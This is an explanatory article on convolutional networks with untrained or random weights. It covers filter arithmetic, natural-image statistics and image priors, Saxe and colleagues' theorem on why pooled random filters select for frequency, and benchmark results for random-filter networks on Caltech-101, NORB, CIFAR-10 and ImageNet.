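# Untrained convolutional networks as image priors and texture generators

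## Convolutional networks before training

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes an image in successive layers, using filters that slide across the image. Each filter is a small grid of multipliers called weights. The weights normally come from training, which shows the network thousands or millions of example images and adjusts the weights a little each time until the output is close to what the trainers want. An untrained network has weights that were set randomly or by design rather than learned from a dataset. Such networks can support object recognition, reproduce textures and restore damaged photographs. Researchers study them largely to find out how much of a vision system's behavior comes from its architecture (its layers, connections, filter sizes, pooling and upsampling) rather than from the values of its weights.

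A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a gray-scale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, so an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is 784 numbers. A color image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. The simplest neural networks, called fully connected, take the numbers as a list and give each one its own weight in every output. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a consequence of this in its chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*. If the pixels of every image are shuffled by the same fixed rule, a person sees only static, but a fully connected network trained on the shuffled images does exactly as well as one trained on the originals. This is because its design, unlike that of a convolutional network, contains no information about which pixels are neighbors.

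### Filters, feature maps and layers

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. Convolution lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. The filter then moves along by one pixel and the calculation repeats, until the filter has covered the whole image. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Convolutions for Images*, works through a tiny case:

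```
image       filter      feature map
0 1 2       0 1         19 25
3 4 5       2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

The 19 is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3, and the other three numbers come from the other three places where the filter fits. The resulting grid, called a feature map, is smaller than the image because a filter two pixels wide fits in only two positions across a row of three. Designers can avoid the shrinkage by adding a border of zeros (padding), or increase it by moving the filter several pixels at a time (a stride greater than 1). Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule that an input of width i, with a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, produces an output of width (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1.

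A filter's weights determine what it detects. A filter one pixel high and two wide, with weights 1 and −1, subtracts each pixel from the one on its left. If white is 1 and black is 0, the result is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 where the two pixels are equal, so the filter detects vertical edges. If the weights are instead random, say 0.3 and −1.1, the result is 0.3 where white changes to black, −1.1 where black changes to white, −0.8 on white areas and 0 on black areas. This filter separates edges from flat areas much less cleanly, but its feature map still has different values for each, and a later stage could use the difference.

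A layer contains many filters, and each produces its own feature map. Each filter has a separate grid of weights for every input channel and sums the results across channels. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function that acts on each number separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolution only multiplies and adds, so without a nonlinearity, two convolutions in a row would amount to a single one with a larger filter, and depth would add very little.

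Pooling combines neighboring responses into one by averaging them, taking the maximum or summing their squares. Averaging the feature map above gives 31, and taking the maximum gives 43. Pooling over 2×2 blocks halves a map's height and width. It also loses some information about position, since the maximum stays the same when a strong response moves by one pixel inside its block. Networks that produce images need the opposite operation, upsampling, which enlarges a feature map. Nearest-neighbor upsampling copies each value into a block, while bilinear upsampling fills the gaps with weighted averages of the surrounding values, which gives smooth ramps. Both follow fixed rules. Some networks instead use a transposed convolution, which spreads each input value over several output pixels with weights that training can adjust.

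A unit is a single number in a feature map, and its receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow as layers are stacked. In the worked example, the 19 depends on four pixels. A second 2×2 filter applied to the whole feature map would yield one number that depends on all nine pixels. Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster.

Random initialization gives all these weights their starting values by drawing each one independently, often from a bell curve centered on zero. The values are random because filters in a layer that started with the same weights would receive the same corrections and stay identical. Training usually changes these starting values. Random filters are filters whose starting values an experimenter keeps fixed instead. To find out what information their feature maps carry, the experimenter can add a trained readout, a simple classifier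 or regression that learns from the fixed features.

### What photographs have in common

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from place to place in an image. A sky that fades gradually toward the horizon consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while grass, gravel and sharp outlines contain high ones. Blurring an image removes the high frequencies and leaves the low ones. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. The square of that strength is the pattern's power, and the power spectrum lists the power at every frequency.

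Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews measurements showing that the correlation between two pixels is strong for neighbors and weakens with distance. It also cites an experiment in which the vision scientist Daniel Kersten asked people to guess missing pixels in pictures with 16 levels of gray. Such a pixel could carry up to 4 bits of information, but from how often people guessed correctly, Kersten estimated that it adds only about 1.4 bits once the rest of the picture is known. These statistics depend little on where in the frame the pixels lie, which *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) treats as perhaps the simplest property to expect of any large and varied image collection.

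Power also falls steadily from low to high frequencies. Simoncelli and Olshausen give the usual form of the law as 1/f<sup>p</sup>, where f is the frequency and p is typically near 2. At p = 2, a pattern with stripes half as wide has a quarter of the power. The exponent varies between collections: *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) fits 2.05 to natural images, while *The Shape of Events* (2026) finds 2.46 for ImageNet, a very large set of labeled photographs. At 2.46, each doubling of frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 5.5. The general pattern persists even when images are heavily altered. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts how the physicist Daniel Ruderman turned a set of gray-scale photographs into pure black and white and found that the exponent moved by only 0.01. Random pixel noise has a flat spectrum, so in a noisy photograph the picture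 dominates at low frequencies and the noise is most noticeable at high ones.

The similarity of neighboring pixels and the falling power spectrum describe the same property of images, since the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlations between pixels. The reason the law holds is less settled. One common explanation is that the visual world looks statistically alike at every scale. Other explanations are based on the edges in images, or on the sizes and distances of objects.

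Neither property comes close to fully describing a photograph. Simoncelli and Olshausen show an image of random noise whose power falls with frequency as it does in photographs, but which contains no edges or contours. They also show a photograph with its power evened out across frequencies, in which lines and edges are still easy to see. A method that favored smooth images would match one important property of photographs but contain no information about objects.

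### What the architecture fixes

Before any weight takes a value, the design of a convolutional network has already settled three things.

The simplest built-in property of a convolutional network is locality, meaning that each response in the first layer depends only on a small patch of adjacent pixels. This suits images in which adjacent pixels are closely related. The layer also applies the same filter at every position. This weight sharing suits images whose statistics are similar everywhere. It also means that shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount, except near the borders. This holds for any weights, including random ones.

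Dumoulin and Visin illustrate these restrictions by writing a convolution as a table of weights. In their example, a 3×3 filter moves over a 4×4 image and produces a 2×2 map. A fully connected layer between the same 16 inputs and 4 outputs would have 64 independent weights. In the convolution, 28 of the 64 are always zero, and the other 36 are copies of the same nine numbers. Training can change only those nine numbers. The difference grows quickly with size. A fully connected layer from one 28×28 grid to another has 614,656 weights, while a single 3×3 filter still has nine.

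In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) separate the two properties by comparing a convolutional network with a locally connected one, whose units have the same receptive fields but a different filter at each position. With P positions, the locally connected network has P times as many weights to learn.

Pooling and upsampling set the scales at which the network works. They determine how large a region each layer summarizes and, in a network that produces images, how large an area of the output each value affects. Fixed upsampling also favors smooth output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, explain that nearest-neighbor and bilinear upsampling act as low-pass filters, which let low frequencies through and weaken high ones. A transposed convolution need not do so, because its weights are learned.

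### Image priors and how to score a restoration

These built-in leanings matter most when many images fit the evidence. If a scratch destroys some of a photograph's pixels, countless images match the remaining ones, including one with random specks along the scratch. The remaining pixels alone give no reason to reject that image. An image prior is whatever makes a method favor some images over others before it uses the evidence.

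Image restoration methods often state the prior as a formula. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) describes restoration as finding the image x that minimizes E(x; x₀) + R(x), where E measures how badly x disagrees with the damaged image x₀ and R penalizes implausible images. A simple choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so favors areas of uniform color. A prior can also be learned from many photographs. The deep image prior, the method introduced in the paper, omits R and relies on the structure of a convolutional network.

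The usual score for a restored image is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a measure in decibels of how close it is to the clean one. Higher is better. The calculation squares the error at every pixel, takes the mean (the mean squared error, MSE) and compares it with the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 in ordinary 8-bit images:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels has an MSE of 625, which gives a PSNR of about 20.2 decibels. A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 8 levels, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. Computing PSNR requires the clean original, so it works in experiments where someone added the damage on purpose, but not for a real old photograph. PSNR also compares images pixel by pixel, so a copy shifted sideways by one pixel may score badly even though it looks the same to a person.

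### Four uses of "untrained"

Researchers apply the word "untrained" to four quite different arrangements.

- Random filters under a trained classifier: the filters keep their random weights, and only a readout on top of them learns from labeled images.
- Designed filters under a trained classifier: someone works out the filters mathematically, for instance as small wave patterns at several scales and angles, and only the readout learns.
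- A random network used to measure images: no weight changes at all, and the feature maps serve as a yardstick for comparing two pictures, for example through Gram matrices, which are tables of average products between pairs of maps.
- A randomly initialized network fitted to one image: the weights start out random and then change until the network's output reproduces a single damaged picture.

With either kind of fixed filter, "untrained" describes only the filters, since the readout has learned from a dataset. The word has a different meaning when a network is fitted to a single image. Fitting changes the weights, often millions of them, by the same kind of step-by-step adjustment as ordinary training, but it uses no other image. Anything in the result that is missing from the damaged image therefore has to come from the architecture, the random start and the way the fitting proceeds. Ulyanov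 and colleagues call their networks untrained for this reason.

A convolutional network has locality, shared filters and a set of scales before it has processed a single example, and all of these affect its output. This matters beyond image restoration, because researchers also study trained vision networks through pictures of what a unit responds to, heat maps of the pixels behind a decision, and measurements of how closely a network's responses resemble those of a brain. Crediting the structure in these results to training requires knowing how much of it the same architecture would show untrained.

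## Recognizing objects with random filters

Many object recognition systems of the 2000s passed an image through a bank of fixed filters, applied a nonlinearity, pooled the responses, and trained a classifier on the result. Engineers usually designed the filters by hand, often as edge detectors at several angles. Researchers who wanted a network to learn its filters from images could test whether the learning helped by leaving the filters random and training only the classifier. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) ran this comparison in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* With the right processing after each filter, random filters came within two percentage points of the same network trained on labeled images.

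### A two-stage network on Caltech-101

The dataset was Caltech-101, a collection of web pictures in 101 categories, including ants, beavers, lotuses and metronomes. The network had only 30 training images per category, about 3,000 in all. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

The network processed each image in one or two stages, and every stage had the same four steps:

1. Filters of 9×9 pixels slide over the image, 64 of them in the first stage. An S-shaped function, the hyperbolic tangent, then limits each response to between −1 and 1, and a multiplier rescales it.
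2. The absolute value turns negative responses into positive ones of the same size.
3. Local contrast normalization subtracts from each response a weighted average of the responses around it, taken over a 9×9 window and over all the feature maps. It then divides the result by the standard deviation in that window, or by a fixed minimum if the standard deviation is smaller.
4. Average pooling shrinks each feature map.

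The group's follow-up, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016; written in 2011), gives the sizes for this layout. The first stage turns a 143×143 gray-scale image into 64 feature maps of 26×26. The second stage produces 256 maps of 4×4, each combining 16 randomly chosen first-stage maps. A logistic regression then learns to classify the image from the resulting 4,096 numbers.

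With one stage, random filters gave 53.3% correct, and training all the filters with labels raised this to 54.8%. With two stages, the figures were 62.9% and 64.7%. Adding a second stage of random filters therefore improved accuracy by 9.6 points, and training both stages with labels added another 1.8. The best network reached 65.5%. Its filters were first learned from unlabeled image patches, by finding small sets of patterns that could be combined to rebuild each patch, and then the whole network was trained with labels. *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features* (LeCun, 2010), a set of slides from the same group, gives 64.6% for a well-known system built on hand-designed features.

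### The steps around the filters

The absolute value and the normalization mattered far more than the filter weights. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reprints the two-stage results for four versions of the stage. In the table, "pretrained" means the filters were learned from unlabeled patches.

| Steps after the filters | Random, fixed | Pretrained, fixed | Random start, then trained with labels | Pretrained, then trained with labels |
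|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, normalization, average pooling | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Normalization, maximum pooling | 37.6% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Average pooling only | 8.8% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 32.0% |

Without normalization, the random network fell from 62.9% to 33.7%. With plain average pooling, it fell to 8.8%. Training made up for much of the loss when only one step was missing. It added 25.8 points to the network without normalization, compared with 1.8 points to the complete one. The bottom row is close to the traditional convolutional network design, whose only nonlinearity was the hyperbolic tangent. Even with pretraining and full training, that design reached only 32.0%, about half the score of the complete stage with random filters.

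Average pooling fails by itself, probably because positive and negative filter responses cancel. For example, on one-pixel stripes that alternate between white (1) and black (0), the filter (1, −1) gives responses that alternate between 1 and −1, which average to 0. A blank wall also gives 0, so the two are indistinguishable after pooling. If the absolute value is taken first, the stripes average to 1 and the wall still gives 0. A random filter has the same problem with any texture whose positive and negative responses cancel.

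The absolute value makes all outputs positive, so the pooled maps passed to the next stage have a large average level. Hand-designed edge filters ignore a constant level because their weights add up to zero, but random weights seldom add up to exactly zero. A random second-stage filter therefore responds mostly to the average level and only weakly to the pattern on top of it. Random filters probably depend so heavily on normalization partly because it subtracts most of this level. When filters are trained, their weights can also shift until they ignore the level.

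In a more direct experiment on normalization in the 2011 follow-up, Jarrett and colleagues ran Caltech-101 images through a two-stage network and recorded the final feature maps. They then adjusted random pixels until the network produced the same maps. With normalization, the recovered pictures looked more like the originals, so the feature maps had kept more information about the image. The network also recognized more objects with normalization, 64.1% against 59%. Its filters were trained on images, so the experiment supports the same conclusion for random filters only indirectly.

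Caltech-101 favored random filters because 30 labeled examples per category give a network with thousands of adjustable filters little to learn from. The follow-up paper also covers CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images per class. A two-stage network scored 47.5% there with random filters and 70.5% after training with labels. The best system, which used pretrained filters, reached 77.6%. The 23-point gap between random and trained filters is many times the gap on Caltech-101. More labels help a trained network improve every filter, but they can improve only the readout when the filters are fixed. The CIFAR-10 network also used smaller filters, maximum pooling and a different nonlinearity, so the number of labels may not fully explain the larger gap.

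### Searching through thousands of architectures

Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms*, searched for good combinations of steps by generating 7,500 three-layer networks with randomly drawn settings. These included the number and size of the filters, the range over which neighboring responses normalized each other, and the thresholds on each response. The task was to tell cars from planes in computer-rendered pictures that varied in position, size, viewpoint and background, after 150 training images of each. Scores ranged from 50%, which is chance, to above 80%. About one network in 500 did substantially better than the rest. The search took a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles.

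The filters in this search started at random, but before the test they adapted, without labels, to video clips, including scenes from the television series *Law & Order*. Other researchers have still treated the search as evidence about random weights. That link comes from *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011), which cites a personal communication from James DiCarlo, a co-author of the search, that random weights performed only slightly worse than pretrained ones. The published results support a related point, that the best networks did well because of their settings rather than one lucky set of filters. When Pinto and colleagues retrained the five best networks from a new random start or on different clips, the scores stayed roughly the same.

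In *Beyond Simple Features*, Pinto and Cox, two of the same researchers, later dropped the video learning and kept all the filters random so that they could test more architectures in the same time. They screened 5,915 two-layer and 6,917 three-layer networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of judging whether two photographs show the same person. They randomly chose the filter width (3, 5, 7 or 9), the pooling width, and the pooling exponent, which varied the pooling from plain averaging to nearly taking the maximum. The accuracy of the three-layer networks again ranged from chance to above 80%. Since every filter was random, this spread came from the architecture and, to a smaller extent, from the particular filter values drawn.

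Picking the best few out of thousands selects for luck as well as quality, so Pinto and Cox tested the winners on pictures of people who did not appear in the screening set. The third-best two-layer network scored 81.5% on this test and the fifth-best 77.8%. A one-layer model with designed wave-shaped filters scored 77.0%. Their best result, 88.1%, came from combining that model with ten random-filter networks and using several croppings of each photograph.

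### What a pooled random filter responds to

These results did not explain why random filters worked. Saxe and colleagues offered an explanation for a case simple enough to analyze mathematically, one convolution layer followed by one pooling layer that sums the squares of its inputs. They asked which input makes a pooling unit respond most strongly.

A pooling unit has access to a region x of the image, n pixels on each side. A filter f, k pixels on each side, slides over that region, and the unit squares every response and adds them up:

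p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)²

The sum runs over all filter positions, and the star stands for convolution. Doubling the contrast of an input quadruples the sum, so the comparison is fair only between inputs of equal strength. Saxe and colleagues considered inputs of norm one, whose squared pixel values add up to 1.

One might expect a filter with no pattern in it to respond best to an input with no pattern in it. Saxe and colleagues proved otherwise. Their first theorem concerns circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around from one edge of the region to the opposite edge. Provided that the filter's strongest frequency is not zero, one of the best possible inputs is a single sinusoid, a pattern of regular stripes:

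x[m, s] = (√2 / n) · cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ)

Here m and s are the row and column, and v and h are the numbers of cycles down and across the region. The pair (v, h) is the frequency at which the filter has the largest amplitude. The phase φ sets where the stripes fall and can take any value. The unit is therefore selective for the frequency and orientation of the stripes, but not for their position. If the strongest frequency is zero, the best input is a uniform patch.

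The proof depends on two properties of the Fourier transform. Circular convolution in pixels becomes simple multiplication in frequencies, so each wave in the input comes out scaled by the filter's amplitude at that frequency. The transform, when suitably scaled, also leaves a sum of squares unchanged. The pooling unit's response is therefore

p(x) = Σ |F(ω)|² · |X(ω)|²

where |F(ω)| is the filter's amplitude at frequency ω and |X(ω)|² is the input's power there. For an input of norm one, the powers |X(ω)|² add up to 1, so the response is a weighted average of the numbers |F(ω)|². An average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest number, so the best input puts all its power into the filter's strongest frequency. An image of real numbers has equal power at each frequency and its mirror image, and the two together form a cosine. The phase has no effect because the formula contains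 only the power of each wave.

### A worked example

The same calculation works on a line of eight positions. Take the filter (1, 0, −1), which subtracts from each pixel the one two places further along, and let it wrap around the ends. A cosine with a period of four pixels and norm one is

½, 0, −½, 0, ½, 0, −½, 0

The filter's responses are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and their squares add up to 4. Moving the wave by half a pixel changes its values to 0.354, −0.354, −0.354, 0.354, repeated once. Every response is then 0.707 or −0.707, so the eight squares are each 0.5 and again add up to 4. The total is 4 at any other phase too.

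An image with a single pixel of value 1 and zeros elsewhere also has norm one. The filter outputs 1 at one position and −1 at another, so the squared outputs sum to 2. The formula gives the same answer. This image contains all frequencies equally, so its response is the average of |F(ω)|² over all frequencies, which is 2 for this filter.

The proof doesn't depend on the obvious structure of the filter (1, 0, −1). The table compares it with (1.2, −0.8, −0.3), a filter whose weights have no apparent pattern. It lists each filter's total response to a norm-one wave that repeats a given number of times across the eight positions.

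| Cycles across eight positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Filter (1.2, −0.8, −0.3) | 0.01 | 1.15 | 2.89 | 3.19 | 2.89 |

A spike gives the irregular filter a total of 2.17. Its best input is a clean wave with three cycles, because that is the filter's strongest frequency. Every random filter has a strongest frequency by chance, and squaring widens the gap between it and the others. In two dimensions the strongest frequency also has a direction, so each random filter has its own stripe width and angle. Several dozen random filters cover a range of widths and angles, roughly as engineers intended when they designed wave-shaped filters.

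The irregular filter, however, is much less selective than the regular one. Its response to an input with either two or four cycles is 2.89, about nine-tenths of its maximum. The theorem identifies the input that produces a unit's largest response, but the unit may be only weakly selective for it.

### Ordinary convolution

Recognition systems generally use valid convolution, in which the filter stays inside the region and never wraps around. The second theorem of Saxe and colleagues extends the result to this case approximately. For any norm-one input x, some sinusoid gives a response of at least

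p(x) − K/n, with K = 4k³‖f‖²

where ‖f‖² is the sum of the filter's squared weights. The argument counts the positions at which the two kinds of convolution differ. They agree wherever the filter fits inside the region, and the wrapped positions along the edges number fewer than 2kn. No pixel of the sinusoid exceeds √2/n, so the squared response at each wrapped position is at most 2k²‖f‖²/n². Multiplying the two bounds gives 4k³‖f‖²/n, which shrinks as the region grows.

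In the one-dimensional example, the filter (1, 0, −1) fits in only six of the eight positions, so the four-pixel wave gives 3 instead of 4 at every phase. The wave is close to the best possible input, which gives 3.41 and also alternates with a period of four pixels but fades toward the ends.

The general bound is loose at small sizes. No norm-one input can produce a response larger than k²‖f‖², so the bound is informative only when the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. Saxe and colleagues illustrate their result with random 6×6 filters on 20×20 regions, which are too small for the bound to rule out a very different best input. They computed the best inputs for those sizes under both kinds of convolution, and these pictures support the claim better than the bound does. They also mention a numerical result from Jarrett and colleagues, who searched for the best input to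 each unit of their own networks by adjusting the pixels step by step. Those inputs were often sinusoids too, and shifting them made little difference.

### Testing the explanation

If convolution gives random filters their selectivity, a network without it should do worse. Saxe and colleagues tested this with pairs of random networks that were identical except that one applied the same filters across the whole image and the other used a different random filter at every location. Both networks squared and pooled their filter responses, and a linear classifier was trained on the pooled responses.

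One of the two test sets came from NORB, which LeCun describes as photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. A pair of cameras photographed each toy from 18 directions and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions, giving 972 image pairs per toy. Half the toys are used for training and half for testing, so a classifier must recognize toys that were not in its training data, as well as handle changes in viewpoint and lighting. Saxe and colleagues used one image from each pair, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and called the result NORB-mono. Their other test set, CIFAR-10-mono, was CIFAR-10 in grayscale.

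The experiment covered eleven combinations of filter size, pooling size and stride, with several random draws for each, for a total of 330 networks. On average, the convolutional networks beat their non-convolutional counterparts by 3.8 ± 0.29 points on NORB-mono and by 1.5 ± 0.93 points on CIFAR-10-mono. Drawing the weights from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution made no difference, as long as the distribution was centered on zero.

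The result agrees with the theorem, but convolution explains only part of the performance. The same kind of linear classifier applied directly to the pixels scored 72.6% on NORB-mono and 28.2% on CIFAR-10-mono, and even the non-convolutional random networks did significantly better. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can only add up weighted pixel values, whereas squaring a filter's response produces products of pairs of pixels. With or without convolution, these products carry information about how neighboring pixels vary together.

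Saxe and colleagues next trained the same eleven architectures, first on unlabeled images and then with labels. Training improved every architecture. On CIFAR-10-mono the best trained network reached 59.5%, against 53.2% for the best random one. But many of the trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes, so someone who had trained only one poorly chosen architecture might have gained more by changing the architecture and leaving the weights random.

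On the standard NORB set, the architecture seemed to contribute even more. A single convolution layer with 48 random filters per image, followed by square pooling, classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. Saxe and colleagues list 94.4% for the trained convolutional networks of Jarrett and colleagues, 88.4% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, and 97.2% for the best method then available. A trained network of nearly the same design as the random one had reached 96.1%, only 0.9 points higher, but the comparison favors the random filters because the random network had 48 feature maps and the trained one had 16. NORB was also a fairly easy test, with five categories of isolated toys. The 6.3-point gap on CIFAR-10-mono, which consists of ordinary photographs, is a better guide to how much learned filters helped at the time.

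### Random weights as a shortcut for choosing architectures

In these experiments, architectures that scored well with random weights also tended to score well after training. This suggested using random-weight scores to choose filter and pooling sizes. Choosing them normally means training a network for every candidate, which takes most of the time, while a random-weight score requires training only the readout. For one representative architecture on NORB-mono, Saxe and colleagues measured 3.6 hours for the full procedure and 0.1 hours for the random-weight score. On CIFAR-10-mono, the times were 28.1 hours and 1 hour.

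The procedure is to score each candidate architecture with random weights, averaging over several draws because single draws vary a good deal, and then train only the best few. If Saxe and colleagues had trained only the three of their eleven architectures with the highest random-weight scores, they would have found the best trained network on both datasets. Three random picks out of eleven would include the best one about 27% of the time on a single dataset, so the result is encouraging, though eleven architectures are not many.

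Saxe and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, using a network with two square-pooling layers. They kept the second layer's settings fixed and used random weights to search for settings for the first. They then trained the most promising candidates and compared them on held-out images. Accuracy rose from 70.6% with hand-chosen settings to 73.1%. The random-weight networks scored far below the trained ones, but this did no harm because the scores were used only to rank settings. A search of the same breadth with fully trained networks was not feasible, so the test could not show how close this method came to the best available settings.

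Saxe and colleagues also proposed that researchers report random-weight scores alongside trained ones, because the architecture can make a learning method look better or worse than it is. Subtracting the random-weight score from the trained score gives a rough estimate of what the learning added.

### How far the explanation reaches

The theorem covers one layer of filters and one way of pooling. The 62.9% network of Jarrett and colleagues took absolute values instead of squares, averaged instead of summing, and normalized its responses in each of two stages. The numerical search for best inputs suggests that something similar happens in such networks. But the theorem, which explains frequency selectivity and shift tolerance, does not include normalization, and removing normalization lowered the random network's accuracy by 29 points.

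Detecting stripes also falls well short of recognizing objects. By the formula for circular convolution, a pooling unit measures the power spectrum of its patch, weighting some frequencies more than others. Two patches with the same power spectrum therefore produce the same response whatever the filter, even if one contains a sharp outline and the other only noise. Simoncelli and Olshausen's noise image, for example, has the power spectrum of a photograph but no edges. Recognition is still possible because each unit covers only a small part of the image. Together the units record how stripe widths and angles vary from place to place, and the readout learns which arrangements go with trucks and which with animals, even though no unit in the network detects a truck.

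In practice, a unit may also respond mainly to something other than its best input. Suppose that power falls with the square of frequency, as it roughly does in photographs. The strongest frequency of the irregular filter in the worked example, three cycles, then has one-ninth the power of one cycle. It contributes 3.19 ÷ 9, or about 0.35, to the response, against 1.15 for one cycle. Ordinary photographs would therefore drive this unit mainly through a frequency to which it is rather insensitive. Preprocessing that evens out local contrast can reduce this imbalance, which may be another reason why normalization helped.

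Saxe and colleagues left open whether the correlation between random and trained scores would persist in deeper networks with more varied nonlinearities. All of these experiments used networks of one to three layers and at most tens of thousands of small or simple images. Researchers later tested random filters on the million-image ImageNet collection.

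## Random filters in deeper networks and on larger datasets

On Caltech-101, random filters came within two percentage points of the accuracy of trained ones, but those networks had only two stages and were trained on about 3,000 images. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be 0.1% accurate. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tried random filters on ImageNet in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) and got a very different result.

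"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) tested random filters in a standard version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The experiments fixed the first few layers at random weights and trained the remaining layers with labels. With every layer trained, the network classified 57.5% of the validation images correctly. Accuracy fell quickly when layers 1 and 2 were random, and it was close to chance with three or more random layers. Filters trained only on man-made objects still beat random filters when reused to classify natural objects.

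Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that their network used ReLU instead of the absolute value of a hyperbolic tangent, as Jarrett and colleagues had used, and that its layers differed in number and size. They thought other layer sizes or other ways of drawing the random weights might give much better results. They also noted that training had failed to converge in the network with three random layers. A network that fails to train scores at chance whatever information its random layers pass on, so the collapse in accuracy does not show that the information was missing.

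The scale of the random weights may have been part of the problem. Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues explain in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) that slightly miscalibrated initial weights can make gradients vanish or explode during training. The forward signal can also shrink or grow from layer to layer. If each of five random layers halves the size of its input, the sixth layer receives values 1/32 the size of the original input.

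### Random AlexNet as a baseline

Research on self-supervised learning produced a version of the experiment in which training worked. Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabeled images by means of an artificial task. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016), the task is to work out the original arrangement of nine shuffled tiles from a picture. To measure what the network has learned, researchers freeze some of its layers, train the rest with ImageNet labels, and compare the result with an AlexNet whose frozen layers are random. The jigsaw paper gives these accuracies:

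| Random, frozen layers | None | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (chance 0.1%) | 57.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% | 34.8% | 27.1% | 12.0% |

Three random layers gave 34.8% accuracy here, so the earlier collapse to chance was probably a failure of training. Accuracy still fell with more random layers, by 9 points with one and by 45 with five. Freezing five layers trained on jigsaw puzzles gave 34.6%, nearly three times the accuracy with five random layers.

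The 12.0% figure became a common reference point. *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise* (Bojanowski and Joulin, 2017) lists it beside self-supervised features that scored between about 30% and 38%, and *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) also cites it. Both took the number from the jigsaw paper, so all three papers report the same measurement.

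Caron and colleagues attribute the 12% result to the convolutional structure, and they built a training method on it. The method sorts unlabeled images into groups according to the network's outputs, trains the network to predict each image's group, and repeats both steps. To get started, it needs the random network's outputs to contain some useful information about which images are similar. But 12% is weak evidence about convolution in particular, since a classifier trained directly on pixels can also beat chance. Saxe and colleagues' pixel classifier scored 28.2% on gray-scale CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

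A stricter test uses a linear readout, which leaves the trained part much less room to make up for poor features. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) introduced the ImageNet version, with a separate linear classifier on each convolutional layer. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) collects the scores:

| AlexNet weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
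|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| "Random rescaled" | 17.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 23.2% | 20.6% |
| Trained with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Each layer of the trained network improves on the one before it, but in the random network only the second layer does. This suggests that random filters become less useful with depth as well as with dataset size.

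The middle row uses the method of Krähenbühl and colleagues, which scales the weights so that all units train at about the same rate. It gains 6 to 8 points at every layer, which seems to confirm that initialization matters, but part of the gain may come from images because the label "random rescaled" may be misleading. On another benchmark, PASCAL VOC, *Colorful Image Colorization* lists the same four scores that the rotation paper gives for "random rescaled", but calls the method "k-means", a procedure that builds filters from groups of similar image patches.

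### Why small datasets favored random filters

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the networks trained on Caltech-101 had overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental details of the few training images. Random filters would then have looked good because the trained networks performed poorly. To see whether AlexNet overfits on ImageNet, they trained it on smaller and smaller subsets. Accuracy was 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per category, 54.1% with 1,000, 47.6% with 500 and 38.4% with 250. Cutting the limit from 1,300 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, so overfitting was slight on the full dataset.

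The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it did not include random-filter networks trained on the same reduced sets. AlexNet failed to train with 5 to 100 images per category, so the experiment could not match Caltech-101's 30 images per category.

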